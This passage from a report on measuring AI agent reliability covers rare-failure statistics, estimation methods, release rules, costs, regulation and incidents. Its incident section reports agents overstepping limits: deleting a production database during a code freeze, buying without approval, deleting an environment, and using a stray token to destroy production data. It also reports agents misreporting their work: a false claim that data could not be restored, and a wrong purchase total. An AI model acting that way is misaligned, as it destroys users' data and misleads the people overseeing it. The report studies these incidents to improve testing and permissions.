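The 3,000 runs have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same order usually aren't. Suppose the agent confuses clinic patients who have the same name. If the company runs 100 orders 30 times each and none involves such a pair, none of the 3,000 runs will show the fault, but the company will have tested only 100 different orders. For a fault that depends entirely on the order, this test rules out only failure rates above about 3%.

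Most faults depend partly on the order and partly on chance, so repeated runs of the same order are not fully independent. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent runs divides the total by 1 + (K − 1)r, where K is the number of runs per order and r is the intraclass correlation. With 30 runs per order and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, which rule out fault rates above 0.4%. Results can also be correlated across orders from the same clinic or under the same insurer's rules.

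Graders can also miss failures. If an LLM judge catches only 60% of severe violations, 3,000 runs with no flagged violations are enough to rule out a true rate of 1 in 600, but not 1 in 1,000.

A sample with no failures also measures only the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a correction can introduce a new fault of any severity, so earlier evidence counts for less after every change. Suppose the company thinks there is a 5% chance that a new prompt makes the agent fail badly in 2% of runs. That possibility alone adds 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000, to the expected failure rate, however good the old version's record was.

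New tests can quickly reduce this worry. An agent with a 2% failure rate would complete 200 runs without a failure only 1.8% of the time. If all 200 runs succeed, the chance that the prompt has introduced the fault drops from 5% to about 0.1%. But 200 runs would probably miss a new fault that occurs once in 5,000 orders.

### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

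Some engineers hoped to save time by extrapolating from how quickly testing uncovers faults. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs. To reach the required reliability, testers would have had to remove 9 to 58 faults from each program, and finding the last of these would have taken 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testers find and remove the most frequent faults first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In data from one command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing increased the average time to the next failure by a factor of only 3.6.

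Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion about self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars did have fatal accidents, measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

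Testing is still useful despite these calculations. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could provide useful evidence about injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and can be tested much faster than they operate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their argument and reject the idea of a fixed limit that applies to every system. They argue that faster computers allow much more simulated testing, but that the main doubts are then whether the simulation and the grading are right.

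According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the bank Nubank can simulate 100 customer-service runs in under ten minutes. At that pace, 3,000 runs would take up to five hours. The three million runs needed for a failure-rate limit of 1 in a million would take up to seven months, and the bank would also need realistic and sufficiently varied customer requests for them. Nubank's simulation replaces tools that can change data with artificial responses, so it doesn't test the effects of those changes, where many severe failures occur.

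### Aiming tests at dangerous situations

A company can get more from its runs by testing situations where severe failures are likely. Suppose one in 500 live orders involves two patients with the same name, and this is the only situation in which the agent sends data to the wrong clinic. The company builds many different orders of this kind and runs the agent on 59 of them. If all 59 runs are clean, the company can rule out a failure rate above 5% in this situation. The overall rate is then at most 5% of 1 in 500, or 1 in 10,000. With random orders, the company would need 30,000 clean runs to establish the same limit.

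The saving depends on the company knowing how often the dangerous situation occurs and knowing every situation that could lead to the failure. Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical about the second assumption for software. A bridge that survives an excessive load will probably survive a normal one, but software often fails because of an unexpected combination of events. They therefore consider stress tests more useful for finding faults than for estimating reliability.

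Adversarial testing, in which people or models search for inputs that make an agent fail, has the same limitation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure doesn't reveal its probability. A clever tester might write an order that the agent mishandles in only an hour, but clinics might not send one like it in ten years.

### Limiting what the agent can do

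Some failures are easier to prevent than to measure. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft computers, recommends that a system's reliability not depend directly on quantities that engineers can't determine accurately. The insurance company could apply this by changing the messaging tool. The tool would look up the clinic that placed the order and attach documents only from that patient's file, instead of accepting any address and attachment. The agent could still try to write to the wrong clinic, but the message wouldn't go there.

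The company then has to check a short piece of ordinary code and the records it uses, rather than show that a language model almost never makes a mistake. Errors can still get through if someone has entered the wrong address for the clinic or put another patient's document in the file, and the agent can still invent a medical fact in a message to the right clinic.

A second check can help with failures that a simple rule can't prevent. Burns and Littlewood study systems with two different channels, one of them built to be very reliable, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. For the insurance agent, an LLM checker could compare every medical statement with the patient's file. If the agent invents a statement in one order out of 1,000 and the checker misses 5% of these, an invented statement would get through in one order out of 20,000.

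That calculation assumes that the checker is no worse on the orders where the agent fails. Littlewood and Strigini warn against this assumption because some inputs are difficult for both systems. If the agent mostly invents facts when a scan is hard to read, the checker may also misread that scan. If the checker missed 50% of the inventions on such orders, about one order in 2,000 would get through with an invented fact. The company therefore has to test the checker on orders where the agent failed.

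### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller samples

Several recent methods try to estimate rare behaviour with fewer runs than direct sampling needs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed one at Anthropic that extrapolates from the riskiest requests in a small test:

1. They estimate the probability that each request produces the unwanted behaviour. Many requests have a small probability even if a single answer looks safe.
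2. They take the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. They fit a line to these on a suitable scale and extend it to a much larger number of requests.

On that scale, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 insurance orders has a 1% chance of a bad failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 3% chance. The negative logarithm falls from 4.61 to 3.51, which is 0.76 times its earlier value. Using the same factor for each further tenfold increase, the method predicts a chance of about 7% for the riskiest of 10,000 orders and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

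In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem but not to show that a rate is below a precise limit. They also depend heavily on the ten riskiest requests and assume that live requests come from the same distribution as the test requests.

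Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one does so once in ten. In 500 samples, the altered model gives about 50 harmful answers. If each was 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated rate for the original is (50 × 0.001)/500, or 1 in 10,000.

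This method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Testing only one answer per request can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers sampled once per request at the model's most predictable setting. After 10,000 samples per request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

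Companies that use another company's model usually can't use importance sampling, because it requires access to the model's internal activity and token probabilities. It is also harder to apply to long runs, because the correction is a product over every token the agent writes, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, software that estimates the probability of a rare event using only a model's prompts and responses. It tries random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates similar prompts and repeats the process. If it keeps the worst 10% at each of three stages, and 20% of the final sample reaches the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

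RareTrap produced estimates for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open-weight models with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and the behaviours tested were extremely long answers and repetition. Eshra and colleagues say the results are reference values for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in live use. The method also needs a measure of severity that varies by degree, as answer length does. "Sent the file to the wrong clinic" is either true or false, so the insurance company would first have to find a measurable warning sign.

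More realistic samples make the results easier to interpret, but they can miss very rare behaviours. When Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations, they aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003% of responses. At that rate, a sample needs around 100,000 responses to have a 95% chance of including one case. The researchers still recommend traditional stress tests for rarer risks. No one has yet shown that any of these methods can estimate the rate of severe failures in long agent runs with real tools, so for now they are most useful for showing a company where to look for such failures.

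### Combining different kinds of evidence

No single piece of evidence is enough to show that a failure rate is very low, but several can support one another. Littlewood and Strigini recommend that evaluators state how confident each piece makes them, including any doubts about the assumptions behind it. The insurance company might combine a restricted messaging tool, stress tests with patients who share a name, and a large sample of ordinary orders.

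*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to combine earlier evidence with test results. The evaluator states only what the earlier evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The evaluator then assumes the least favourable distribution of failure rates that fits this statement and updates it with the test results.

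Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. The number of clean runs depends on its initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000:

| Initial confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 830 |
| 80% | About 1,730 |
| 50% | About 3,270 |

Strong earlier evidence can therefore replace a large part of the testing, but weak evidence cannot replace any of it. The 90% figure also needs evidence to justify it. For messages sent to the wrong clinic, a thorough inspection of the messaging tool's code could be enough. If the figure rested only on an engineer's general impression that the agent is careful, the smaller test would be misleading.

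### A release rule for the insurance agent

In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), researchers recommend setting reliability thresholds before an agent moves from testing to live use, with stricter ones where it acts without a person's approval. The insurance company could draw 3,000 different past orders at random, run the agent once on each in a working copy of its systems, and use parts of this sample for several requirements:

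| Requirement | Evidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Success within the rules | Full grading of 400 random runs | The whole 95% confidence interval is at or above 85% |
| Consistency | Four more runs on 100 of the orders, for five in total | The whole 95% confidence interval for outcome consistency is at or above 0.80 |
| No invented medical facts | A nurse checks 300 random runs | None, which rules out rates above 1% |
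| No patient data to the wrong recipient, no access to another patient's file, no second submission | Code checks all 3,000 runs | None, which rules out a combined rate above 1 in 1,000 |
| The same forbidden actions in dangerous situations | 59 different orders for each known situation | None, which rules out rates above 5% in that situation |

Suppose 364 of the 400 runs succeed. The success rate is 91%, with a confidence interval of about 88% to 93%, so the agent meets the first threshold. In the consistency test, the results are as follows:

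| Successes in five runs | Orders | Consistency of each order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 87 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 7 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 6 | 0.04 |

The average is 0.90, and the lower end of its confidence interval is about 0.84, so the agent passes this test too. The nurse finds no invented facts. But in one of the 3,000 runs, the agent sends a patient's prescription history to a clinic with a similar name. Because of that failure, the company doesn't release this version, regardless of its other scores.

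The company can then restrict the messaging tool, add the failed order to the regression suite, and test the new version on fresh orders. It shouldn't just repeat the test, because an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The rule can also reject a good agent, since one with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. The company therefore has to aim for a rate well below its threshold.

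A smaller company may have only 300 suitable orders. If those runs are clean, it could release the agent with a nurse approving every message and submission, and record each forbidden action the agent attempts. After another 2,700 orders without a forbidden attempt, it would have as many clean runs as the larger company and could consider removing the approval step. If it changed the model or the harness along the way, it would have to restart the count.

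## What a full evaluation costs and who has reason to pay for it

A release rule like this takes thousands of runs and many hours of a nurse's time, while a spot-check takes an afternoon. To compare their costs, suppose a run costs $5 in model fees, including the LLM judge, and an hour of staff time costs $100.

### A budget for one version

The insurance company tests a version of its agent on 200 orders, ten times each. A nurse then reads 5% of the transcripts, working back from the finished form. Each transcript takes her 45 minutes. In the spot-check, she looks at 20 runs for 15 minutes each.

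| | Full evaluation | Spot-check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 20 |
| Model fees | $10,000 | $100 |
| Transcripts a person reads | 100 | 20 |
| Reading time | 75 hours | 5 hours |
| Cost of reading | $7,500 | $500 |
| Total | $17,500 | $600 |

Running ten trials per order is mainly worth paying for when the company compares two versions of its agent. For the earlier agent that succeeds 80% of the time, ten trials per order cost $9,000 more than one, but narrow the margin of error for new orders only from about 5.5 percentage points to 4.5. A company that only wants to know whether its agent meets the required success rate should spend that money on testing more orders.

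### The cost of tasks and upkeep

The company also has to pay for the test itself. Suppose each order takes nurses and engineers four hours to prepare, and the working copy of the insurer's website and other systems takes 500 hours to build. Over the year, the company replaces 80 orders, spends 160 hours keeping the copy up to date, and evaluates eight versions of the agent.

| Item | Cost in the first year |
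|---|---|
| Preparing 200 orders | $80,000 |
| Building the test environment | $50,000 |
| Replacing orders and updating the environment | $48,000 |
| Model fees for eight versions | $80,000 |
| Reading transcripts for eight versions | $60,000 |
| Total | $318,000 |

A full evaluation costs $318,000 in the first year, and about three quarters of that is staff time. The total falls to $188,000 in the second year because the orders and the environment are already built. Eight spot-checks would cost $4,800.

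If the company handles 36,000 orders a year, the first-year evaluation costs about $9 per order. If a failed order costs the company $200 in extra work and lost fees, the evaluation pays for itself by preventing about 1,570 more failures than the spot-checks would, or 4.4% of orders. A company with a tenth of the orders would have to prevent failures in 44% of them to break even, so it would do better with a smaller test and a nurse who approves each submission.

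This calculation leaves out rare disasters, such as a leak of patient data, which could cost more than the whole evaluation. The company's $200 also excludes harm to other people, such as a patient who waits two more weeks for a drug, so the company has reason to spend less on testing than its patients would want.

To test for rare failures, the earlier release rule requires 3,000 orders run once and 400 repeat runs, for $17,000 in fees. But if nurses and engineers spent four hours on every order, preparation would cost $1.2 million. The company can avoid most of that preparation cost by preparing full solutions for only the 400 orders it grades in full and using code to check the others for forbidden actions.

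For a rough comparison, *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) cites an estimate that evaluation can easily take 10% to 15% of what an organisation spends on models in live use. The insurance company spends $180,000 a year on live runs, so its $80,000 in test fees is 44% of that. If it limited test fees to 15%, it could pay for 675 runs per version, or about three trials of each order.

### What published evaluations have cost

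The $5 price per run is an assumption, but dividing published bills by the number of runs gives real prices to compare it with. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects prices from a public leaderboard that runs different models in the coding agent OpenHands. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, 2026) gathers prices for other tests, including Princeton's HAL leaderboard.

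| Evaluation | Published bill | Price per run | Price of 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL, nine benchmarks | About $40,000 for 21,730 runs | $1.84 | $3,700 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | $715 to $935 for 500 tasks | $1.43 to $1.87 | $2,900 to $3,700 |
| GAIA, questions that need tools | $122 to $1,305 for 165 tasks | $0.74 to $7.91 | $1,500 to $15,800 |
| Commit0, writing software libraries | $64 to $674 for 54 tasks | $1.19 to $12.48 | $2,400 to $25,000 |
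| PaperBench, replicating research papers | About $9,500 for 20 papers | $475 | $950,000 |

The assumed $5 is within the range of costs for GAIA and Commit0. If each task took as long as replicating a paper, running ten trials on each of 200 tasks would cost more than almost anyone could afford.

Graders can be expensive too. On PaperBench, the agent's model fees were about $400 per paper. Grading with a small judge model added $66, but a larger judge would have cost about $830, twice as much as the agent.

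The choice of model affects the bill even more. Kapoor and colleagues list September 2025 prices of $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The insurance agent reads about 1.8 million tokens in 60 steps, which would cost $27 with Opus and $0.18 with Gemini. At those rates, 2,000 runs would cost $54,000 with Opus and $360 with Gemini, before any discount for text the provider has already processed.

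Most of these bills cover only one run per task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800, which many companies can afford. A university group that wanted to compare 20 agents with eight runs each would need about $128,000. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs would similarly raise HAL's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. It warns that if only the large AI companies can afford reliable measurements, outsiders will struggle to check them.

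The published costs also leave out staff time. Kapoor and colleagues report that before HAL, setting up a single existing benchmark could take one person a week.

### Ways to reduce the bill

Evaluators can save money by running fewer tasks. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computation for ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change in model rankings. For agents, the best reduction it found was a factor of 2 to 3.5, using Ndzomga's method of keeping only tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% in earlier attempts.

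That method preserves rankings but not success rates. It would drop most of the insurance company's routine cases, so the company couldn't compare the resulting score with its 85% threshold.

Shi and colleagues shorten the runs instead:

1. They collect finished runs by other agents on the same benchmark, with their results.
2. They train one small program to predict success and another to predict failure from what an agent has done so far. An agent that keeps making the same edit and getting the same error, for example, will probably fail.
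3. They start the new agent and apply both programs after every step.
4. If either is confident enough, they stop the run and record its prediction as the result.

On three benchmarks, early stopping saved 13% to 26% of steps. The predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time, and an agent's measured success rate changed by one or two percentage points on average. That is accurate enough for a first look at a new version, but a two-point error could hide the difference between two good versions. Early stopping is also unsuitable for detecting severe failures. An insurance run may look successful at action 50 and then send the wrong patient's file at action 58.

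A company can also save the state of a run partway through and start several new runs from there. If the harness sends the whole history to the model each time, later actions use more tokens, so starting the insurance agent at action 41 skips two thirds of its actions but only 45% of the tokens. The company also has to save much more than files. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, an essay on evaluation software, lists the conversation, the agent's memory, the database, the clock and any unfinished jobs.

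Staff time is the largest cost, so models that could write good tests would help more. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models may still save a nurse some time on the first draft, because drafting a test from a past insurance order is easier than designing a research evaluation.

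### Cheaper models and longer runs

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the model fees for reaching a given benchmark score fall about 13-fold a year. Starting in early 2025, the fee for scoring 75% on a difficult science exam fell from 30 cents per question to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

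Their five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so the 13-fold figure may not apply to agents that use tools for hours. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) included software problems and found a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year, though with few data points for software. They also found that the cost of running the newest and best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because these models are larger and reason for longer. As a result, the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or increased.

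These findings are compatible. The same exam gets cheaper if the evaluator always picks the cheapest model that can reach last year's score, but a company that wants the best model has to test that model at its current price. Cottier (2025) points out in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that an ability that is expensive to test today will soon be cheap for many people to use, so waiting for the price to fall means testing too late to prepare.

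A 13-fold drop in fees would cut the insurance company's bill for eight versions from $80,000 to about $6,000, but its first-year total would fall only from $318,000 to $244,000. If the agent also took on work with 120 steps instead of 60, each run would use four times as many tokens and the nurse might need twice as long to read it. The total would then be about $323,000, slightly more than the original $318,000.

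Pilditch and colleagues describe the same problem at the UK AI Security Institute. Runs are getting longer and new agents arrive more often, but the number of expert hours can't grow as fast. Long runs are also so expensive that evaluators can afford few repetitions, which makes the scores less certain.

### How long a result stays useful

An evaluation result applies to one version of an agent, so its value depends on how long the company uses that version. The four OpenAI releases in the earlier replay study came out over about seven months, roughly one every ten weeks. If the insurance company switched to a new model that often, a $17,500 evaluation would cost $1,750 per week of use, compared with about $670 if it switched twice a year.

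Prompts and harnesses can change faster still. Between 4 March and 16 April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that later turned out to reduce its quality, about one every three weeks. Fully evaluating each change at that pace would cost the insurance company about $5,800 a week, so it makes sense to match the test to the change. After rewording a prompt, the company could run its 200 orders once for $1,000, which would probably reveal a ten-point drop but not a two-point one. It could save the full evaluation for a new model, a new tool or a wider set of permissions. Small changes can add up, though, so it should also run the full evaluation at fixed intervals.

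The orders, graders and test environment stay useful longer than any result. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* calls this infrastructure the most durable layer of an agent system, because a team can keep it after replacing the model or harness. The essay also describes how teams end up without it. They keep tasks in one file, grading prompts in a shared spreadsheet and failures in chat screenshots, and after a few months nobody can repeat the test.

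Tests that measure the limits of the best models stop being useful sooner. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that would take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. By November, METR had added much longer tasks. The insurance company has less of this problem because it needs orders that resemble its live work, not ones that the newest model can't complete.

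### Why there is no common method

Cost can explain why a company skips a full evaluation. It doesn't explain why companies that do evaluate their agents use such different methods.

Private data and custom workflows are the best-supported obstacles, because teams named them in interviews by Pan and colleagues. But they explain the lack of shared tasks better than the lack of a shared method. Two companies that keep their orders private can still run each order several times, record the same test conditions and report a margin of error.

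Another explanation is that the costs come before the benefits. The insurance company spends $130,000 before its first test run, and benefits only later, when testing prevents a bad release. Bolt, the app-building company, started on evaluations only after its agent had many users, which fits this explanation. But a few cases can't show how often the delay leads teams to put off a full evaluation. Better evidence would have to compare what companies spent on testing with the losses they avoided.

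Companies may also avoid sharing their evaluations because competitors could reuse them. If the insurance company published its 200 orders, a rival could save $80,000. Hugging Face finds a lot of duplicated spending. An AI company, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to test the same model on the same benchmark, because earlier teams published a score without the transcripts. This is evidence that teams share too little, but the cause could be poor documentation or the risk of leaking test answers rather than fear of competitors.

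Model developers and the companies that deploy agents may each leave the testing to the other. A developer can't test every customer's harness and private data. A company deploying an agent, such as an insurer, can't see how the model was trained, and may wrongly assume that a model with good published scores is safe to use, even though the harness alone can change a score by ten points or more. It is conjecture whether many companies make this mistake.

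Kapoor and colleagues found direct evidence that incompatible tools make evaluation harder. Model providers use different formats for the same functions and count tokens differently, and many agents work only with certain models. Harnesses also had no common interface, and some failed without reporting an error, which lowered scores. Some vendors may benefit from making it hard to switch, but these findings don't show that they do it on purpose. The researchers' software cut the time needed to add a benchmark from weeks to hours, so the problem is at least partly solvable.

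A simpler explanation is that the field has no consensus on how to measure an agent's reliability beyond its accuracy, as researchers at Princeton University wrote in a March 2026 letter to the US government. So even a company with the money and the data has no standard procedure to follow.

### Shared tools and guidance

Several projects are trying to make evaluations easier to share. Inspect, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute, runs evaluations and records them in a common log format. Other tools, such as the institute's Transect, can work from the same logs. Every Eval Ever, a project described by Hugging Face, provides a common format for results and converts logs from Inspect and other software into it. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* proposes a portable contract between agents and the software that tests them.

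A common format lets another team find the model version and regrade the runs without paying to repeat them. It doesn't show whether the tasks resemble live work or how many trials are enough. If ten companies send requests to the same insurer, they could also split the $50,000 cost of a working copy of the insurer's website while keeping their patients' files private.

Official guidance is less developed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked the public for advice on the security of AI agents. One reply, the Princeton letter, recommended that NIST standardise tests with repeated runs, changed conditions and measures of the agent's confidence. It also suggested stricter requirements where failures do more harm, as in IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that sets target failure rates according to the consequences of failure. NIST's January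 2026 notice on benchmark practices and the July guidance from the network of government institutes don't yet fill this gap, since the July guidance doesn't cover agents.

International standards mostly concern how an organisation manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to assess its risks and monitor its AI systems. A company can be certified under it without showing that its agent reaches any particular success rate. A separate series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers testing AI systems.

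### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, comes closest to a general testing duty. Its main requirements apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The provider, which develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, has to test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions. A deployer that uses someone else's system has to follow those instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

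The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The Act leaves the method to the provider and technical standards. It doesn't specify a number of trials or require a margin of error, although a threshold expressed as a probability is hard to check without both.

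No general US federal law requires companies to test agents before using them, so their duties depend on the sector and the place. For companies that handle patient data for American clinics, the HIPAA Security Rule requires periodic evaluations of their security measures, including after relevant changes. Those evaluations could cover the insurance agent's access to files, but they don't have to measure how often it fills in a form correctly.

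New York City has a more specific rule for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The rule, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses the software. The auditor calculates how often the software selects or favours people of each sex and ethnic group. But the rule doesn't require repeated runs of the same case or a margin of error, so an employer could comply with an audit that runs each application once, even if the software would give some applicants a different result on a second run.

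## What happens when high-stakes agents ship on informal checks

Few of these laws would stop a company from releasing an agent after a spot-check. If the insurance company did so, harm could follow in several ways:

- The sample misses a rare, severe failure. If the agent sends a file to the wrong clinic in one order out of 500, a check of 20 orders will be clean 96% of the time. At 3,000 orders a month, the company should then expect about six leaks a month.
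- A change breaks something that used to work. An engineer shortens the agent's messages to clinics, and the agent stops explaining which date it needs. Clinics reply with the date of the latest prescription instead of the first. The forms look complete, and nobody reruns the orders that the old version got right.
- The company widens permissions because easy cases went well. A nurse approves a month of routine requests and finds few mistakes, so the company drops the approval step and gives the agent appeals as well. If clinics send 300 appeals a month and the agent succeeds in 60% of them, 120 will fail with nobody watching.
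- Nobody can reconstruct the decision to release. Six weeks later, a clinic reports that it received the wrong file. The company has no record of the version or the test orders, so it can't tell when the fault began and may have to recheck about 4,000 orders.

Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show what agents with real powers have done, although the public evidence about earlier testing is mostly thin.

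### Replit's deletion of a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The agent could change his app's live production database. As Fortune (2025) reported, Lemkin had put a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. It deleted the database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

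The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. In a post that LatestLY quotes, he reported that the rollback had worked. The lasting damage was small, but it could have been large if he had believed the agent. The agent also wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for any mistake, and the agent was wrong about the rollback.

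*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* mentions that internal assessments had judged Replit's agent capable but doesn't describe them, so there is no basis for calling them informal. A reproducible evaluation that included a code freeze would probably have revealed a frequent tendency to ignore it.

Tighter permissions were still the better remedy, because they protect the data even if the tendency is too rare to find. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development should never have been able to delete production data. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

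### Operator's unrequested purchase

Operator was an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) is a reporter's first-hand account of using it soon after its release. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered and logged in to grocery services for it, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. Operator bought eggs for $13.19, more than twice the lowest price it had found, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. It didn't ask him first, although its safeguards required approval for purchases, and it reported the wrong total.

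In this case, the earlier testing was formal and is public. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company first ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected use. It found 13 errors, of which eight were easy to reverse and five were hard to undo or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then added safeguards and tested them on 607 tasks with risky actions. On average, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. Outside testers from 20 countries also tried to get around the safeguards, and OpenAI first released the agent to a limited group of users.

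The evaluation showed before release that the agent sometimes failed to ask for approval. If the 8% miss rate held in live use, the agent would make 80 of every 1,000 purchases without asking. OpenAI still released it, as a preview that refused banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks. That is defensible for groceries, but the risk grows with longer tasks. If a task has ten actions that need approval and the agent has an independent 8% chance of not asking about each one, it would fail to ask at least once 57% of the time.

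Four months later, OpenAI (2025) reran the confirmation test on a new version of Operator, which asked for confirmation in 94% of cases overall and in 100% of financial transactions. The overall gain of two points may be chance. The strength of the evidence from the perfect score depends on how many transactions the test contained. If transactions were one of the test's 20 categories and all were the same size, there were about 30, which would rule out only miss rates above about 10%. A spending limit of zero would have been a more reliable safeguard for a request to find a price.

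OpenAI's second report also shows how quickly a comparison can become impossible. The company had written a new privacy test since January but could no longer run it on the first version, because its software had changed too much.

### Amazon's Kiro and the deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, a spending tracker for customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, went down. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change the system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

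Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. It blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. The agent could have chosen the deletion and the role could have allowed it, so the two explanations are compatible. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon agent, a claim Amazon calls entirely false.

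Without details of how Amazon tested Kiro, outsiders can't tell whether the testing was informal. Even a careful evaluation could have missed this failure, because an agent tested with the permissions Amazon meant to grant might have been unable to delete the environment and so would have passed. Comparing the role's actual permissions with the intended ones would have taken less work and been more likely to find the problem. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

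Accounts of such incidents can also overstate an agent's part in them. After reports that AI-written code had caused several outages on Amazon's shopping site, Amazon said only one had involved AI tools. It attributed the damage in that case to an engineer's error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. Amazon has an interest in this explanation because it sells AI coding tools, but limiting how far an error can spread would help whether a person or an agent made it.

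### PocketOS and a token in the wrong file

The best-documented case of 2026 concerns PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and customer records. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the account of the company's founder. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. On 24 April, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes:

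1. The agent ran into credentials that didn't match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.
2. It looked for a way to do so and found an access token for Railway in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full access to the company's account.
3. The agent sent Railway a single delete command for a volume that held the production database.
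4. Railway's API carried out the command at once. The same deletion on Railway's website would have waited 48 hours.
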